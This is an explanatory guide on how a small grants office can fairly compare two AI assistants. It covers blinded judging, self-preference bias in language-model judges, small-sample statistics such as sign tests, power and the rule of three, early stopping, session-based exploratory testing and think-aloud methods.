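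Stripping out style often removes part of what the user wants. GDPval's experts took layout into account, and Claude did especially well on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude's win rate was 14% on plain-text tasks but 46% on PDFs and 48% on slides. Attractive layout may explain some of that gap, though Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks also tended to come from different occupations. A blinded test that turned everything into plain text could not have detected Claude's advantage in layout, which might matter to an office whose panel reads formatted summaries.

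A reasonable compromise is to judge twice. The judge first compares the plain-text versions for accuracy and completeness and locks those verdicts, then sees the same pairs in their original formatting and rates layout and tone. The office should report the second round separately because it is less well blinded. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much energy AI systems use for their work, reused GDPval's tasks and gave its judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, cleaned-up text and images of the finished pages together, with names masked and positions balanced. This is quicker, but a page's appearance can then influence the verdict on accuracy.

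### Names hidden and names shown

Ansari and colleagues also tested what hiding the names achieves. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered the 620 questions and then ranked all eight answers, including their own. Wins alone don't easily show whether models favour their own answers, because a good model may deserve to rank itself first. The researchers therefore compared the position each model gave its own answer with the average position the other seven gave it. If the others ranked an answer 4.2 on average and the model that wrote it ranked it 3, the bias is 1.2 positions.

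With names hidden, all eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions. The bias ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions, using the same answers and judges but labelling each answer with its model's name. On those questions, the bias was 1.24 with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown, a difference of 0.094 positions (95% interval 0.040 to 0.148).

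Hiding the names did almost nothing to prevent the bias, which was slightly smaller when the judges saw the names. The judges seem to have responded to something in the answers themselves, perhaps a familiar style or kind of evidence. An office that wants a language model as a judge should therefore choose one from a company that makes neither A nor B.

Hiding names can still help when people do the judging. A human judge has no answer of their own in the list, so the bias that Ansari and colleagues measured has no direct human equivalent. But people form expectations from prices, news and months of use, and Morabito and colleagues found that these expectations can change how people rate a model. A language model's training data may contain little about a rival released after its training ended, so the rival's name may not create such expectations.

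The measure would also miss some effects of names. If the label "Claude Opus 5" led every judge, including Opus itself, to move that answer up one place, the gap between Opus and the other judges would stay the same, and the average change in bias would be zero even though the ranking had changed. Each condition also ran only once, and the physicians' review of the answers was still incomplete. The office could learn more about its own staff by asking two colleagues to judge the same 30 pairs, each seeing the names on a different half, though so few pairs would reveal only a large effect.

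The study supports allowing ties. Its judges had to put all eight answers in strict order. For 100 questions, the researchers asked for a second ranking without the five scoring criteria. The two rankings put pairs of answers in the same order 91.5% of the time, but the full order matched only 16.1% of the time, because answers of similar quality swapped places. A side-by-side comparison without ties would record many of those swaps as preferences.

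### Conversations and agents

Conversations are harder to compare than single replies. The tester's second message depends on the first reply, so the two conversations soon diverge and the judge is no longer comparing replies to the same messages. But judging only the opening replies can be badly misleading. Ansari and colleagues had eight models play the doctor in 200 medical teaching cases, and judges ranked the conversations at several lengths. Qwen 3.5 122B came first when the judges saw only two turns, one from each speaker, and last when they saw all eight.

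To keep the comparison fair, these researchers had another model, Mistral Small 3.1, play the patient in every conversation, with the same private instructions for each case. The doctors could still ask different questions. A small office can do something similar with a colleague who plays the applicant or a member of the panel from a written brief. The colleague shouldn't know which assistant is which either. A person will find it harder than a program to behave consistently.

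Often a fixed set of follow-ups is enough. Staff at the grants office probably ask for similar things after most summaries, such as a version half as long or a list of the applicant's other funders. The office can include two or three of these messages in the plan and send them to both assistants whatever the first reply was. Some will fit badly, for instance if one assistant has already listed the funders. The office can also give both assistants the same conversation, including one first reply chosen at random, and compare only what they write next. This keeps the context identical, but one assistant must continue from a reply it didn't write.

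An agent's identity is even harder to hide. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task, for example by opening the application folder, looking up the charity and filling in a spreadsheet. The tester sees its buttons, progress messages and requests for permission, and any of these can identify the product within seconds. One remedy is for a colleague to run both agents and give the judge only the finished spreadsheets, with the file names changed, much as GDPval did. The judge then can't assess what the agent is like to work with, which may be what the office most wants to know.

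Some of that experience can be measured without a blinded judge. The colleague can time each run and count how often the agent stopped to ask a question or needed rescuing, and knowing the models' names is unlikely to affect those numbers much. If both models are available outside their own products, the office can also run them in one neutral interface. This compares the models fairly, but staff will work with the products, and a good interface may be a sound reason to choose one. Another option, described in the section on diaries, is to assign the assistants at random during ordinary work.

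When judges have to see the names, it helps if they first write down which assistant they expect to win, and on which criteria. This doesn't remove the effect of their expectations, but it shows readers which verdicts to treat with more caution. If a judge expected A to win on tone, a verdict for A is weaker evidence than a verdict for B.

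## What a small number of trials can show

Once every verdict is locked, the grants office opens the key and counts the wins. In the invented example, A wins 19 of the 30 real pairs, B wins 8, and the judge calls 3 ties. A has more than twice as many wins as B, but two equally good assistants would sometimes produce a split this uneven by luck.

### How surprising is 19 to 8?

The sign test calculates how often that would happen. It leaves out the three ties and treats each of the other 27 pairs as a fair coin toss. The 27 tosses can come out in 2²⁷, or 134,217,728, equally likely ways, and B wins eight or fewer in 3,505,699 of them, or 2.6%. The office would also have noticed an equally wide lead for B, so the test doubles this figure to give a two-sided p-value of 0.052.

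If the judge had no overall preference, a split at least this wide would still turn up about once in 19 tests. This doesn't mean there is a 5.2% chance that the assistants are equally good, because that chance also depends on how plausible a tie was to begin with. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so the office's result narrowly misses. Changing one verdict would make the split either 20 to 7, with a p of 0.019, or 18 to 9, with a p of 0.12. The experts in GDPval disagreed often enough that a second judge would probably change several verdicts.

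Ties also affect the result. If the judge had been forced to choose, p would be 0.016 if all three ties had gone to A and 0.20 if they had gone to B. Dropping ties is standard, but the test then measures only which assistant the judge prefers when there is a preference. The p-value also doesn't show how many ties there were, and 20 ties in 30 trials would mean that the choice between assistants hardly matters.

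An interval is more informative than a p-value. A won 70% of the untied pairs, and the exact 95% interval runs from just under 50% to about 86%. It contains every true share under which this result would not be too surprising. If the true share were 50%, A would win 19 or more pairs about 2.6% of the time, just above the 2.5% allowed on each side, so the interval includes 50%. The result is compatible with no preference and also with a judge who prefers A six times out of seven.

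Wilson's method, a common approximation, gives 52% to 84%, which excludes 50%. Either method is acceptable, but an office that computed both and reported the one it liked would be choosing its criterion after seeing the result, so the plan should name the method. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that calculates both kinds of interval.

### How many pairs would settle it

Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size. Suppose the judge truly prefers A in 65% of untied pairs, and the office wants an 80% chance of a significant result. The calculation has three steps:

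1. With n pairs and no real preference, luck moves A's observed share by a typical amount, the standard error, of 0.5/√n. Significance requires a share about 1.96 standard errors above 50%, which is 0.98/√n.
2. With a true share of 65%, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35)/√n, or 0.477/√n. To clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true share must lie 0.84 of these standard errors above it, which is another 0.40/√n.
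3. The gap between 50% and 65% has to cover both amounts, so 0.15 = 1.38/√n. This makes √n about 9.2 and n about 85.

The exact sign test counts in whole wins and is slightly stricter, so 90 untied pairs is a safer target. The same calculation for other preferences shows how quickly the numbers grow:

| True preference for A | Untied pairs needed for 80% power | Chance that 27 untied pairs show a significant lead for A |
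|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 84% |
| 70% | 47 | 41% |
| 65% | 85 | 22% |
| 60% | 194 | 10% |
| 55% | 783 | 3% |

If the true preference for A is 65%, the office's test had about a one in five chance of reaching significance, so we can conclude very little from the fact that it didn't. A significant result would have overstated the preference, because A has to win at least 74% of 27 pairs to reach significance.

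Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied similar arithmetic to Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous replies. Lee's rule of thumb is that 90% power takes about 2.63/δ² votes, where δ is how far the true preference is from 50%. Among pairs of models with at least 200 untied votes, the median δ was 0.32, which takes only 26 votes to detect. But a tenth of the pairs had a δ of 0.082 or less, which takes 395 or more. Lee concludes that an inconclusive comparison is often a sign that the test was too small, rather than evidence that the models are equal.

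Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and putting the estimate into the formula. In one of the paper's examples, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, which gives a required sample of 731 votes. But the 95% interval for 28 wins out of 50 runs from about 42% to 69%, so the required number could be as low as 74 or have no limit. It is safer for the office to plan for the smallest preference it would act on. If a 55% preference wouldn't change its choice, it doesn't need 783 pairs.

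### Five draws of one prompt are not five trials

The office could judge 150 pairs without finding more applications by having each assistant summarize every application five times. This would provide less than five times the evidence, because results from the same application aren't independent. If an application is a bad scan that B can't read, B will probably lose all five pairs, and the last four will add little.

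Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variation in scores into two parts. One part comes from the choice of prompts, since some are harder than others, and the rest comes from the randomness of each draw. Call the prompts' share of the total variation ρ. Averaging k draws per prompt divides the random part by k but does nothing to the prompts' part. With n prompts, the variance of the average is therefore the total variation times

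(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) / n

If all n × k draws were independent, the multiplier would be 1/(nk). Dividing the first by the second gives what survey statisticians call the design effect:

1 + (k − 1)ρ

With five draws per prompt and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so 150 draws from 30 prompts give about as much information as 50 independent draws. That number would be 150 if ρ were 0 and 30 if ρ were 1. Adding more draws per prompt can't raise it above 30/ρ, which here is 60. For a 70% pass rate, an office that treated all 150 draws as independent would report a margin of about 7 points either way, when the true margin is about 13.

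The office can roughly estimate ρ from a trial run. ρ is near 1 if the same applications fail on every draw, and near 0 if failures are spread evenly over all the applications. Miller's worked example uses pass-or-fail questions with every level of difficulty equally common, which makes ρ one third. In that case, a second draw cuts the variance by a third, six draws cut it by five ninths, and no number of draws can cut it by more than two thirds.

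The same problem arises when prompts resemble each other. Miller found that the correct standard error for DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, was about three times the naive one. The questions therefore give only as much information as about a ninth as many independent questions would. A grants office would have a milder version of the problem if one consultant had written eight of the 30 applications.

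For the same number of judgements, new prompts are always worth at least as much as new draws, so the office should normally add applications. But extra draws can be cheaper. Suppose that, of the ten minutes the judge spends on a pair, eight go on reading the application and two on comparing the summaries. In the 300 minutes that 30 pairs take, the judge could instead do 25 applications with two draws each. With a ρ of 0.5, those 50 pairs are worth about 33. Five draws each would allow only 16 or 17 applications, worth about 28. So two draws are slightly better than one, and five are worse than either. (A judge who sees the same application twice may also remember the first verdict.)

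Extra draws make more sense when prompts are scarce, as with the office's two applications in Welsh, or when the question is about a single prompt. If staff will use one template every day, the office may want to know how often it goes wrong, which only repeated draws can show. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the model will run at that temperature, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make the differences between prompts larger.

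Comparing assistants by pass marks takes even more data than comparing them by preference. Miller also gives a formula for the smallest gap between two models' average scores that a test can reliably detect, allowing for both models' tendency to do badly on the same questions. With 30 applications, one draw from each assistant and the paper's illustrative assumptions, the gap in pass rates would need to be about 34 percentage points. Ten draws each would reduce this to 19 points, and unlimited draws to 17.

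### Failures that never turned up

If none of A's 30 summaries contains an invented figure, A's true rate of inventing figures could still be nearly 10%. At a rate p, the chance of 30 clean summaries in a row is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 9.5%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After n trials with no failures, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) offered the rule as a reminder to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. At a 10% rate, the office would get about 24 summaries with invented figures from 240 applications.

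A clean record is also evidence only about failures that somebody would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was before accepting a count of zero. If the judge compared the summaries with each other but not with the application, 30 clean summaries provide almost no evidence about missing funders.

The sign test is a better way to compare two assistants than the rule of three. If A has no failures in 30, the rule of three puts its failure rate at up to 10%. If B has one failure in 30, its observed rate is 3.3%, and a careless reader could conclude that B is safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing methods in this way gives incoherent results. The sign test counts only the applications on which one assistant passed and the other failed. If A never failed, B would have to fail on six applications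 before the difference became significant, since five failures to none gives a p of 0.0625.

Turned around, the same arithmetic gives the chance of seeing a failure at least once in n independent trials:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In 30 trials, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 78.5% if it happens 5% of the time, and 26% if it happens 1% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the office would need 59 trials at a rate of 5% and 299 at a rate of 1%. Extra draws help find failures that occur at random, but not those that depend on the application. If A fails only on budgets in euros, and no sampled application has one, even a thousand draws won't reveal the failure.

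### The five-user rule

Software designers have argued over this formula for three decades. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) applied it to 11 studies in which researchers listed the problems found by watching people use software or by asking evaluators to inspect it. Nielsen and Landauer modeled the number of different problems found after i people as N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ), where N is the total number of problems and λ is the chance that one person reveals an average problem. Across the studies, λ averaged 0.31, so the formula predicts that five people will reveal about 84% of the problems (1 − 0.69⁵).

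Nielsen (2000) popularised the result in a web column, and designers turned it into a rule, still in use, that five users are enough. *Developing and Applying a Usability Testing Methodology for a Website*, a tutorial on testing with stroke survivors and their carers, repeats that four or five users will uncover about 80% of the issues in less formal testing.

The 1993 paper was more careful, estimating that the best number of test users was 7 for a small project and 20 for a very large one. It explained the advice to use about five partly by noting that designers usually fix the problems they find and then test again, and that the fixes often introduce new problems. λ also varied from 0.12 to 0.58 between studies. At 0.12, the value for a suite of office programs, five users would find only 47% of the problems. Fifteen people tested that suite, and 76 of the 145 problems they found came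 up with only one person, which strongly suggests that others remained.

In *Beyond the five-user assumption*, Faulkner (2003) tested 60 users and then drew random groups from them to measure how much the results depended on chance. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, and others found only 55%. The worst result was 80% with groups of ten and 95% with groups of twenty. Someone who runs only one group of five therefore can't rely on the average of around 85%.

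The formula also assumes a single average λ, although some problems are much easier to find than others. Suppose half of an assistant's faults each appear in 60% of its summaries and the other half each appear in 2%. The average is 31%, so the formula predicts that five summaries will reveal 84% of the faults. They will actually reveal nearly all of the common faults and about a tenth of the rare ones, or 54% overall. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* gives the narrower claim that the evidence supports, which is that five users find 85% of the problems that affect at least 31% of users on the tasks tested.

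Rare faults may also be the serious ones. Woolrych and Cockton (2001), in *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, reexamined their own data and found that the formula held for simple counts of problems but could mislead once they considered how frequent and severe the problems were. For example, if an assistant often writes long sentences and occasionally doubles the sum requested, five summaries will almost certainly reveal the long sentences but may miss the doubled sum.

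### Stopping early and testing many criteria

The plan fixed a stopping point to prevent repeated checking, such as judging a few more pairs to see whether a p of 0.052 falls below 0.05. Repeated checking, often called peeking, raises the rate of false alarms. If A and B are equally good and the office runs the sign test once, after 30 untied pairs, it will wrongly declare a winner 4.3% of the time. If it runs the test after every pair and stops at the first significant result, that rate rises to 13.4%.

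The remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) recommend a method devised by the statistician Stuart Pocock in the 1970s. It uses the same threshold at every check and keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. For two checks, the threshold is about 0.029. An office that planned to check after 15 and 30 untied pairs could stop early only if one assistant had won at least 13 of the first 15. Otherwise, an assistant would need to win at least 22 of the 30, compared with 21 if the office tested only once.

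This can save a lot of work when the gap between models is large. Arviv and colleagues simulated the method on the published results of vision-language models, which read images as well as text. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the method usually needed no more than 40% of the data. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically used all of it and often still found no winner. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that close models may need almost the full set.

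With recent methods, testers don't need to schedule the checks. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) shows how to turn any ordinary test into one that a tester can check at any time and that matches the original if it runs to the end. Holmes and Walker (2026) get a similar result in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* by predicting at each step whether the ordinary test would end up significant.

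Another approach treats the evidence as a running bet, as *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) does when testing how well models read price charts. The tester starts with an imaginary £1 and, before each pair, stakes 40% of the current purse on A at even odds. A win multiplies the purse by 1.4 and a loss multiplies it by 0.6. If the judge has no preference, the chance that the purse ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, whenever the tester decides to stop. After 19 wins and 8 losses, the purse would hold about £10, which is encouraging but short of £20.

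Testers can also stop when the estimate is precise enough, whichever side is ahead. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, applied this rule to nine evaluations of about 2,000 trials each. It would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials, and it changed the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. But with pass-or-fail scoring the rule still needed at least 300 trials, so it is little help to an office running 30. Pilditch's software also makes stopping harder when the measured success rate is below 1%, because a short run can easily miss a rare event.

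The office can't validly apply any of these methods to its existing result, because it planned a single test and has already seen the outcome. It can treat the 30 pairs as exploration and plan a new test on fresh applications. If one pair in ten is again a tie, it will need about 100 applications to get 90 untied pairs. It has about 200 in reserve, but the judging would take nearly 17 hours.

Testing many criteria makes false alarms more likely, as the earlier example of ten qualities showed. With a threshold of 0.05 and no real differences, ten independent criteria would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Holm's procedure corrects for this. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of criteria, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.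 If four criteria give 0.008, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30, the first passes because it is below 0.0125, and the second fails because it is above 0.0167. Only one difference counts, although three p-values were below 0.05. Unlike the 40% figure, the procedure doesn't assume that the criteria are independent.

The correction has to cover every comparison the office made, including those it leaves out of the report. Chandrahas applied Holm's procedure to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions, correcting for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each of the three would have been significant if tested alone, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03. Chandrahas had only total scores, and comparing the models question by question would probably have found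 more significant differences.

### What 30 applications can settle

A small sample can show that something is possible. If one of A's summaries invents a deadline, that is enough to establish that A can invent deadlines. The sample gives only a rough estimate of how often this happens, since one failure in 30 is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.1% to 17%. The same limit applies to a single long run, which is covered in the section on documenting one as a case study. Small samples can also detect large differences. If the judge had really preferred A 80% of the time, 27 untied pairs would probably have been enough to detect it.

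Small trials are bad at ranking close competitors and at ruling out rare failures. To detect a 55% preference for one assistant, the office would need more pairs than it has applications, but a difference that small probably wouldn't matter to the funding panel. Rare failures do matter. A summary that doubles the sum requested could mislead the panel, and if this happens once in 200 applications, a test of 30 summaries has an 86% chance of missing it. The office should therefore have someone check the figures in every summary, whichever assistant it chooses.

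## Exploratory sessions and thinking aloud

The office's plan set aside an afternoon for the tester to use both assistants freely and follow up anything odd. This is the best chance of finding problems that nobody thought to list. But it also allows selection bias again, and readers of the notes can't see where it occurred. Software testers have a method for making such work checkable without scripting it.

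### Charters and session sheets

Jonathan Bach and his brother James led a team that looked for faults in a large software product without written test steps. Every day Jonathan needed to know what each tester had covered. Some gave detailed notes, some told exciting stories about bugs, and others said little more than that they had tested things. The brothers therefore divided the work into sessions, as Jonathan explains in *Session-Based Test Management* (2000).

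A session is "an uninterrupted block of reviewable, chartered test effort", usually lasting about 90 minutes. It starts from a charter, a sentence or two stating what to test or what kind of problem to look for. The tester ignores email and phone calls and fills in a session sheet that someone else can examine. The sheet holds the charter, the tester's name, the start time, any data files, notes, faults in the product and questions about the testing itself. It also estimates how the time was split between testing, investigating faults and setting up. These estimates are rough, and the three shares on the sample sheet that Bach printed add up to 110%.

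Testers may leave the charter to follow up something important, and they estimate how much of the session they spent on this "opportunity" work. Afterwards the tester and the manager go through the sheet together, discussing what happened, what the session achieved, what got in the way, what remains to do, and how the tester feels about it. Asking how the tester feels is useful with AI models because it gets the kind of unease that OpenAI's testers felt about GPT-4o into the record. Bach compares neglected sheets to "rambling ransom notes or vaguely technical haiku", and the team's sheets got worse when it tried dropping these debriefings.

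His article describes one team's experience, with no comparison group, and he admits that a persuasive tester could still slant the sheets. He also accepts a colleague's point that good testing doesn't strictly need this much structure. He recommends the structure where accountability matters, which includes the office's choice if anyone who wasn't there has to trust the notes.

### A session for the grants office

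A model may make a mistake once and then not repeat it, so the tester has to open several new chats, send the same prompt in each and count how often the problem returns. The office also needs to save every prompt and reply, and to note which applications the session used, because they can't be reused in a later confirmatory test.

One of Bach's rules needs changing. If a tester spent nearly the whole session off the charter, Bach's team rewrote the charter to match what the tester had done. This works for tracking which parts of a product the team has covered, but in a hands-on test it would make a chance discovery look like the result of a deliberate search. The office should keep the original charter and write underneath it what happened instead.

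Bach's team kept a folder of sheets with only the charter filled in, and testers picked the next one from it. The office can do the same and ask several colleagues to write the charters. A finance officer will anticipate different problems than the person who answers applicants' calls, so the sessions will depend less on one tester's habits.

A charter for the office might read: "Explore what A and B do when an application lacks something the summary needs, and look for summaries that hide the gap." It gives the tester a direction but leaves the choice of prompts to them. The completed sheet below is invented, like the rest of the example.

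| Part of the sheet | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tester and time | Finance officer, Tuesday, 10:00 to 11:30 |
| Expectation | A will handle gaps better |
| Applications | Four scans with pages missing, from the reserve, now marked as used |
| Use of time | 50% trying things, 35% following up problems, 15% setting up and writing |
| On and off charter | 80% on, 20% off |
| Tried | The usual instruction on all four scans, then a question to each assistant about what was missing |
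| Problem 1 | A gave an end date that the application lacks. In five new chats with the same prompt, A gave a date in three. B said in all five that there was none. |
| Problem 2 | B added up a budget with a page missing and gave no warning. Tried once. |
| Off charter | Asked for versions half as long. A left out the partner organisations again. |
| Question for the office | Should a summary point out missing pages, or should staff catch them earlier? |

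The tester expected A to do better but recorded a problem with it, which makes the entry a little more credible. Three out of five is still a very rough figure, with an exact 95% interval of about 15% to 95%, and it comes from a single application. But the session produced the hypothesis that A invents end dates more often than B, which is precise enough to test on fresh applications.

### Saying thoughts as they come

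A session sheet contains only what the tester thought worth recording. A tester who doubts a total, scrolls back to the form, finds the figure and moves on probably won't write that down. But if this happens with most of A's summaries, the office loses time every day. In a think-aloud session, the tester says what passes through their mind while working, and an observer records it.

In 1980 many psychologists accepted verbal reports as a source of ideas but distrusted them as evidence. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the reliability of a report depends on what a person has to do to produce it. People can report what they are attending to at that moment because it is in short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon described three levels of report. At Level 1 the thought is already in words. At Level 2 the person first has to put something into words, such as a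 shape or a picture. Level 3 takes further mental work, such as picking out thoughts of a certain kind or working out the reasons for an action. They predicted that only Level 3 would change how people think, because it makes them attend to things they would otherwise ignore. One of their examples is a driver who has to report every hazard, and so has to keep checking whether each thing on the road is one.

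When a tester in the grants office says "forty thousand, but the form said thirty-eight, where was that", they are speaking a thought as it comes. "I trust this summary because it breaks the costs down" is an explanation, and the tester might never have formed that reason if no one had asked for it.

The timing of the report also matters, because people remember the separate steps of a long task poorly. Researchers often make this worse by asking afterwards how someone did the tasks in general, which invites a plausible reconstruction. Ericsson and Simon give the example of asking people whether they broke a problem into smaller goals. Anyone could say yes, so a description of a particular goal that fits the problem and the person's other behaviour is much stronger evidence. Similarly, "I had to look up the end date three times" is more useful to the office than "A was easy to work with"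 at the end of an afternoon, and the office can check it against the screen recording.

They also point out that the steps of a repeated task become automatic, which leaves people less to report. A tester who has used A for months may therefore say less while working with A than with B. An observer could easily conclude that A causes less trouble for everyone, when it only causes less trouble for that tester.

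### Whether talking changes the work

Fox and colleagues tested the prediction in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did the same task in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no relation to how well people performed (a correlation of −0.03), but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked in silence. Every form of speaking tended to slow people down.

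In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assigned 640 people to think aloud and 60 to work without that instruction on a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to make 24. On the same problems, the speakers found the solution in 49% of attempts and the others in 53%, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.067). The speakers took 125.1 seconds on average, against 117.7 for the others. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that speaking didn't greatly change how people solved them. However, the researchers discarded 1,240 of 6,400 spoken attempts because the person said nothing relevant, and they couldn't filter the other group in this way, so the comparison isn't entirely clean.

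These results are reassuring about accuracy on tasks with a right answer, but a hands-on test often ends in a preference, and there is less evidence on how thinking aloud affects preferences. In an experiment that Russo and colleagues published in 1989, speaking changed accuracy on two of four tasks, one of which was choosing between two gambles. That task is more like choosing an assistant than arithmetic is. The office should therefore use think-aloud sessions to find problems and the blinded comparison to decide between A and B.

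The finding about explanations also matters in practice. If the observer asks "why do you believe that figure?", the tester may check it, and will then catch more of the assistant's mistakes than staff would on a normal day.

### Running the session

The observer explains the task, gives the tester a short practice and then says as little as possible. Garas, Blair and Conrad (2003), in *Conversational Interaction in Cognitive Interviews*, note that Ericsson and Simon's procedure limits the observer to initial instructions and reminders to keep thinking aloud, and that survey researchers who borrowed the method changed it in important ways. A neutral reminder, such as "Please keep talking", avoids suggesting that there is a mistake to find, as "Are you sure?" would.

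The office should record the sound and the screen, and keep the log of prompts and replies. Software can produce the first transcript, but someone has to check it against the recording, especially the figures, since "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike. The next step is to cut the transcript into segments, each containing one thought, and put the time and the state of the screen beside each. Here is an invented extract:

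| Time | On the screen | Tester's words |
|---|---|---|
| 04:10 | A is writing | "It'll do bullet points again." |
| 04:31 | First lines of the summary | "Forty thousand. Okay." |
| 04:38 | Scrolls down and up twice | Silence, 50 seconds |
| 05:28 | Application, page 3 | "No, that's the total with match funding." |

The observer's interpretations belong in a separate column so that a second person can read the segments without seeing them. The section on coding failure notes explains how to build categories from this material.

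One complication of testing a chatbot, absent from Ericsson and Simon's problem-solving tasks, is the wait while the model writes. Testers fill it with predictions, such as the remark about bullet points, or with thoughts about the previous reply. The predictions are worth keeping because they show what the tester expected before reading the reply. But testers will talk more while waiting for a slower assistant, so counting remarks per assistant would be misleading unless the office marks the waiting time separately.

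Thinking aloud can also change the prompts. If the tester dictates them, a stray remark may end up in one, so the tester should type prompts and record speech on a separate device. Some products deliberately use spoken thoughts as input. *PointAloud* (Gmeiner, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026) presents an architectural design program that turns them into notes and offers AI suggestions in response. With such a product, thinking aloud is part of using it, so an observer can't separate the two. With an ordinary chatbot, a tester who has just said aloud what they want may type a fuller prompt than usual. The office can look for this by comparing the length of prompts in think-aloud sessions with prompts from everyday work.

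The last complication is that it is hard to read a dense page and talk at the same time, so testers fall silent just when they are judging the reply. Wurgaft and colleagues used software that told people to speak up if they had been too quiet over the past 20 seconds, which suits a puzzle but would keep interrupting someone reading a summary. It is better to let testers finish and then ask what they were thinking while they read. They answer from memory, but only seconds after reading, and the screen recording shows where they scrolled and what they went back to.

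### What two recent studies got from it

*Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 15 people seeking health information from a chatbot. The researchers built an interface that resembled ordinary chat products and used OpenAI's GPT-4o, so that the model and layout stayed the same throughout. Each person imagined themselves in two of six situations, such as having migraines or insomnia, during a recorded session of about an hour. Two researchers corrected the automatic transcripts while watching the recordings and noted when people retyped a prompt, reread a reply or scrolled back.

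Eight of the 15 participants said that the empty text box left them unsure what to write. Ten had trouble with long, dense replies. Some read only the bold headings, others jumped to the closing summary, and three scanned for words such as "doctor". Comparing finished replies would not have revealed these habits, which matter to an office whose panel will be reading summaries. Readers who look only at the bold text would miss a warning in the third paragraph.

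Participants had also filled in a questionnaire about how well they monitor their own thinking, and scored 16 out of 19 on average. In the sessions they described putting a lot of effort into planning prompts and judging replies, which the researchers say the questionnaire had not shown. This may be right, but the interviewer had encouraged them to explain how they wrote prompts and interpreted replies, and asked for more detail when something was unclear. On Ericsson and Simon's account, such requests create some of the reflection the study reports. Participants' on-screen actions, such as restarting a conversation to add a forgotten symptom, are less open to this doubt.

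Think-aloud sessions can also help researchers fix a test before they run it. For *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) were preparing an experiment on an AI fact-checking aid. For each claim, the aid gave a verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, an explanation and two documents of evidence. Five people first worked through six claims while thinking aloud. After three sessions, the researchers saw that people were reading the evidence and often ignoring the AI, because the documents were enough to decide whether a claim was true, which was all the task required. The researchers changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. They also replaced claims that people found vague, familiar or hard to understand. In two further sessions, participants' attention shifted towards the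 AI.

Two sessions are weak evidence that the change worked, and the change pushed people towards what the researchers wanted to study. The early sessions were informative anyway. The 208 participants in the main experiment still said they used the evidence more than anything else, in 68% of decisions against 52% for the AI's explanation. The five testers had also often asked who wrote the documents, but the researchers left the names out to avoid bias and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Missing sources became a common complaint in the experiment, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

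The office can do the same before it freezes its plan, by listening to a judge think aloud over two or three pairs of summaries from outside the sample. If the judge never opens the application, the pass mark on invented figures won't work. The test's layout may also affect whether judges open the source documents. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same page, one click away, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. They report that only 10% to 28% of people clicked in earlier studies that used links to outside websites.

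### Different observers, different problems

The main weakness of all these methods is that the findings depend on who is watching. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Of the 93 problems the evaluators listed in total, 20% were reported by all four and 46% by only one. Agreement was higher on severe problems, with 41% reported by all four and 22% by only one.

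On average, one evaluator found about half of the problems that the four found between them. A pair would have found between 71% and 77%, and three nearly 90%. The shares of all the problems on the tapes are presumably lower, because the four may have missed some.

Experienced evaluators also report different problems from the same sessions. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, gave recordings of five users to 19 experienced professionals. Nine of them analysed moderated sessions, and each reported on average 33% of the problems the nine found together. Nine people produce a longer combined list, so the lower figure doesn't mean they were worse than the earlier four. In *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, Hertzum and Jacobsen found the same pattern among novices and experts and for both cosmetic and severe problems.

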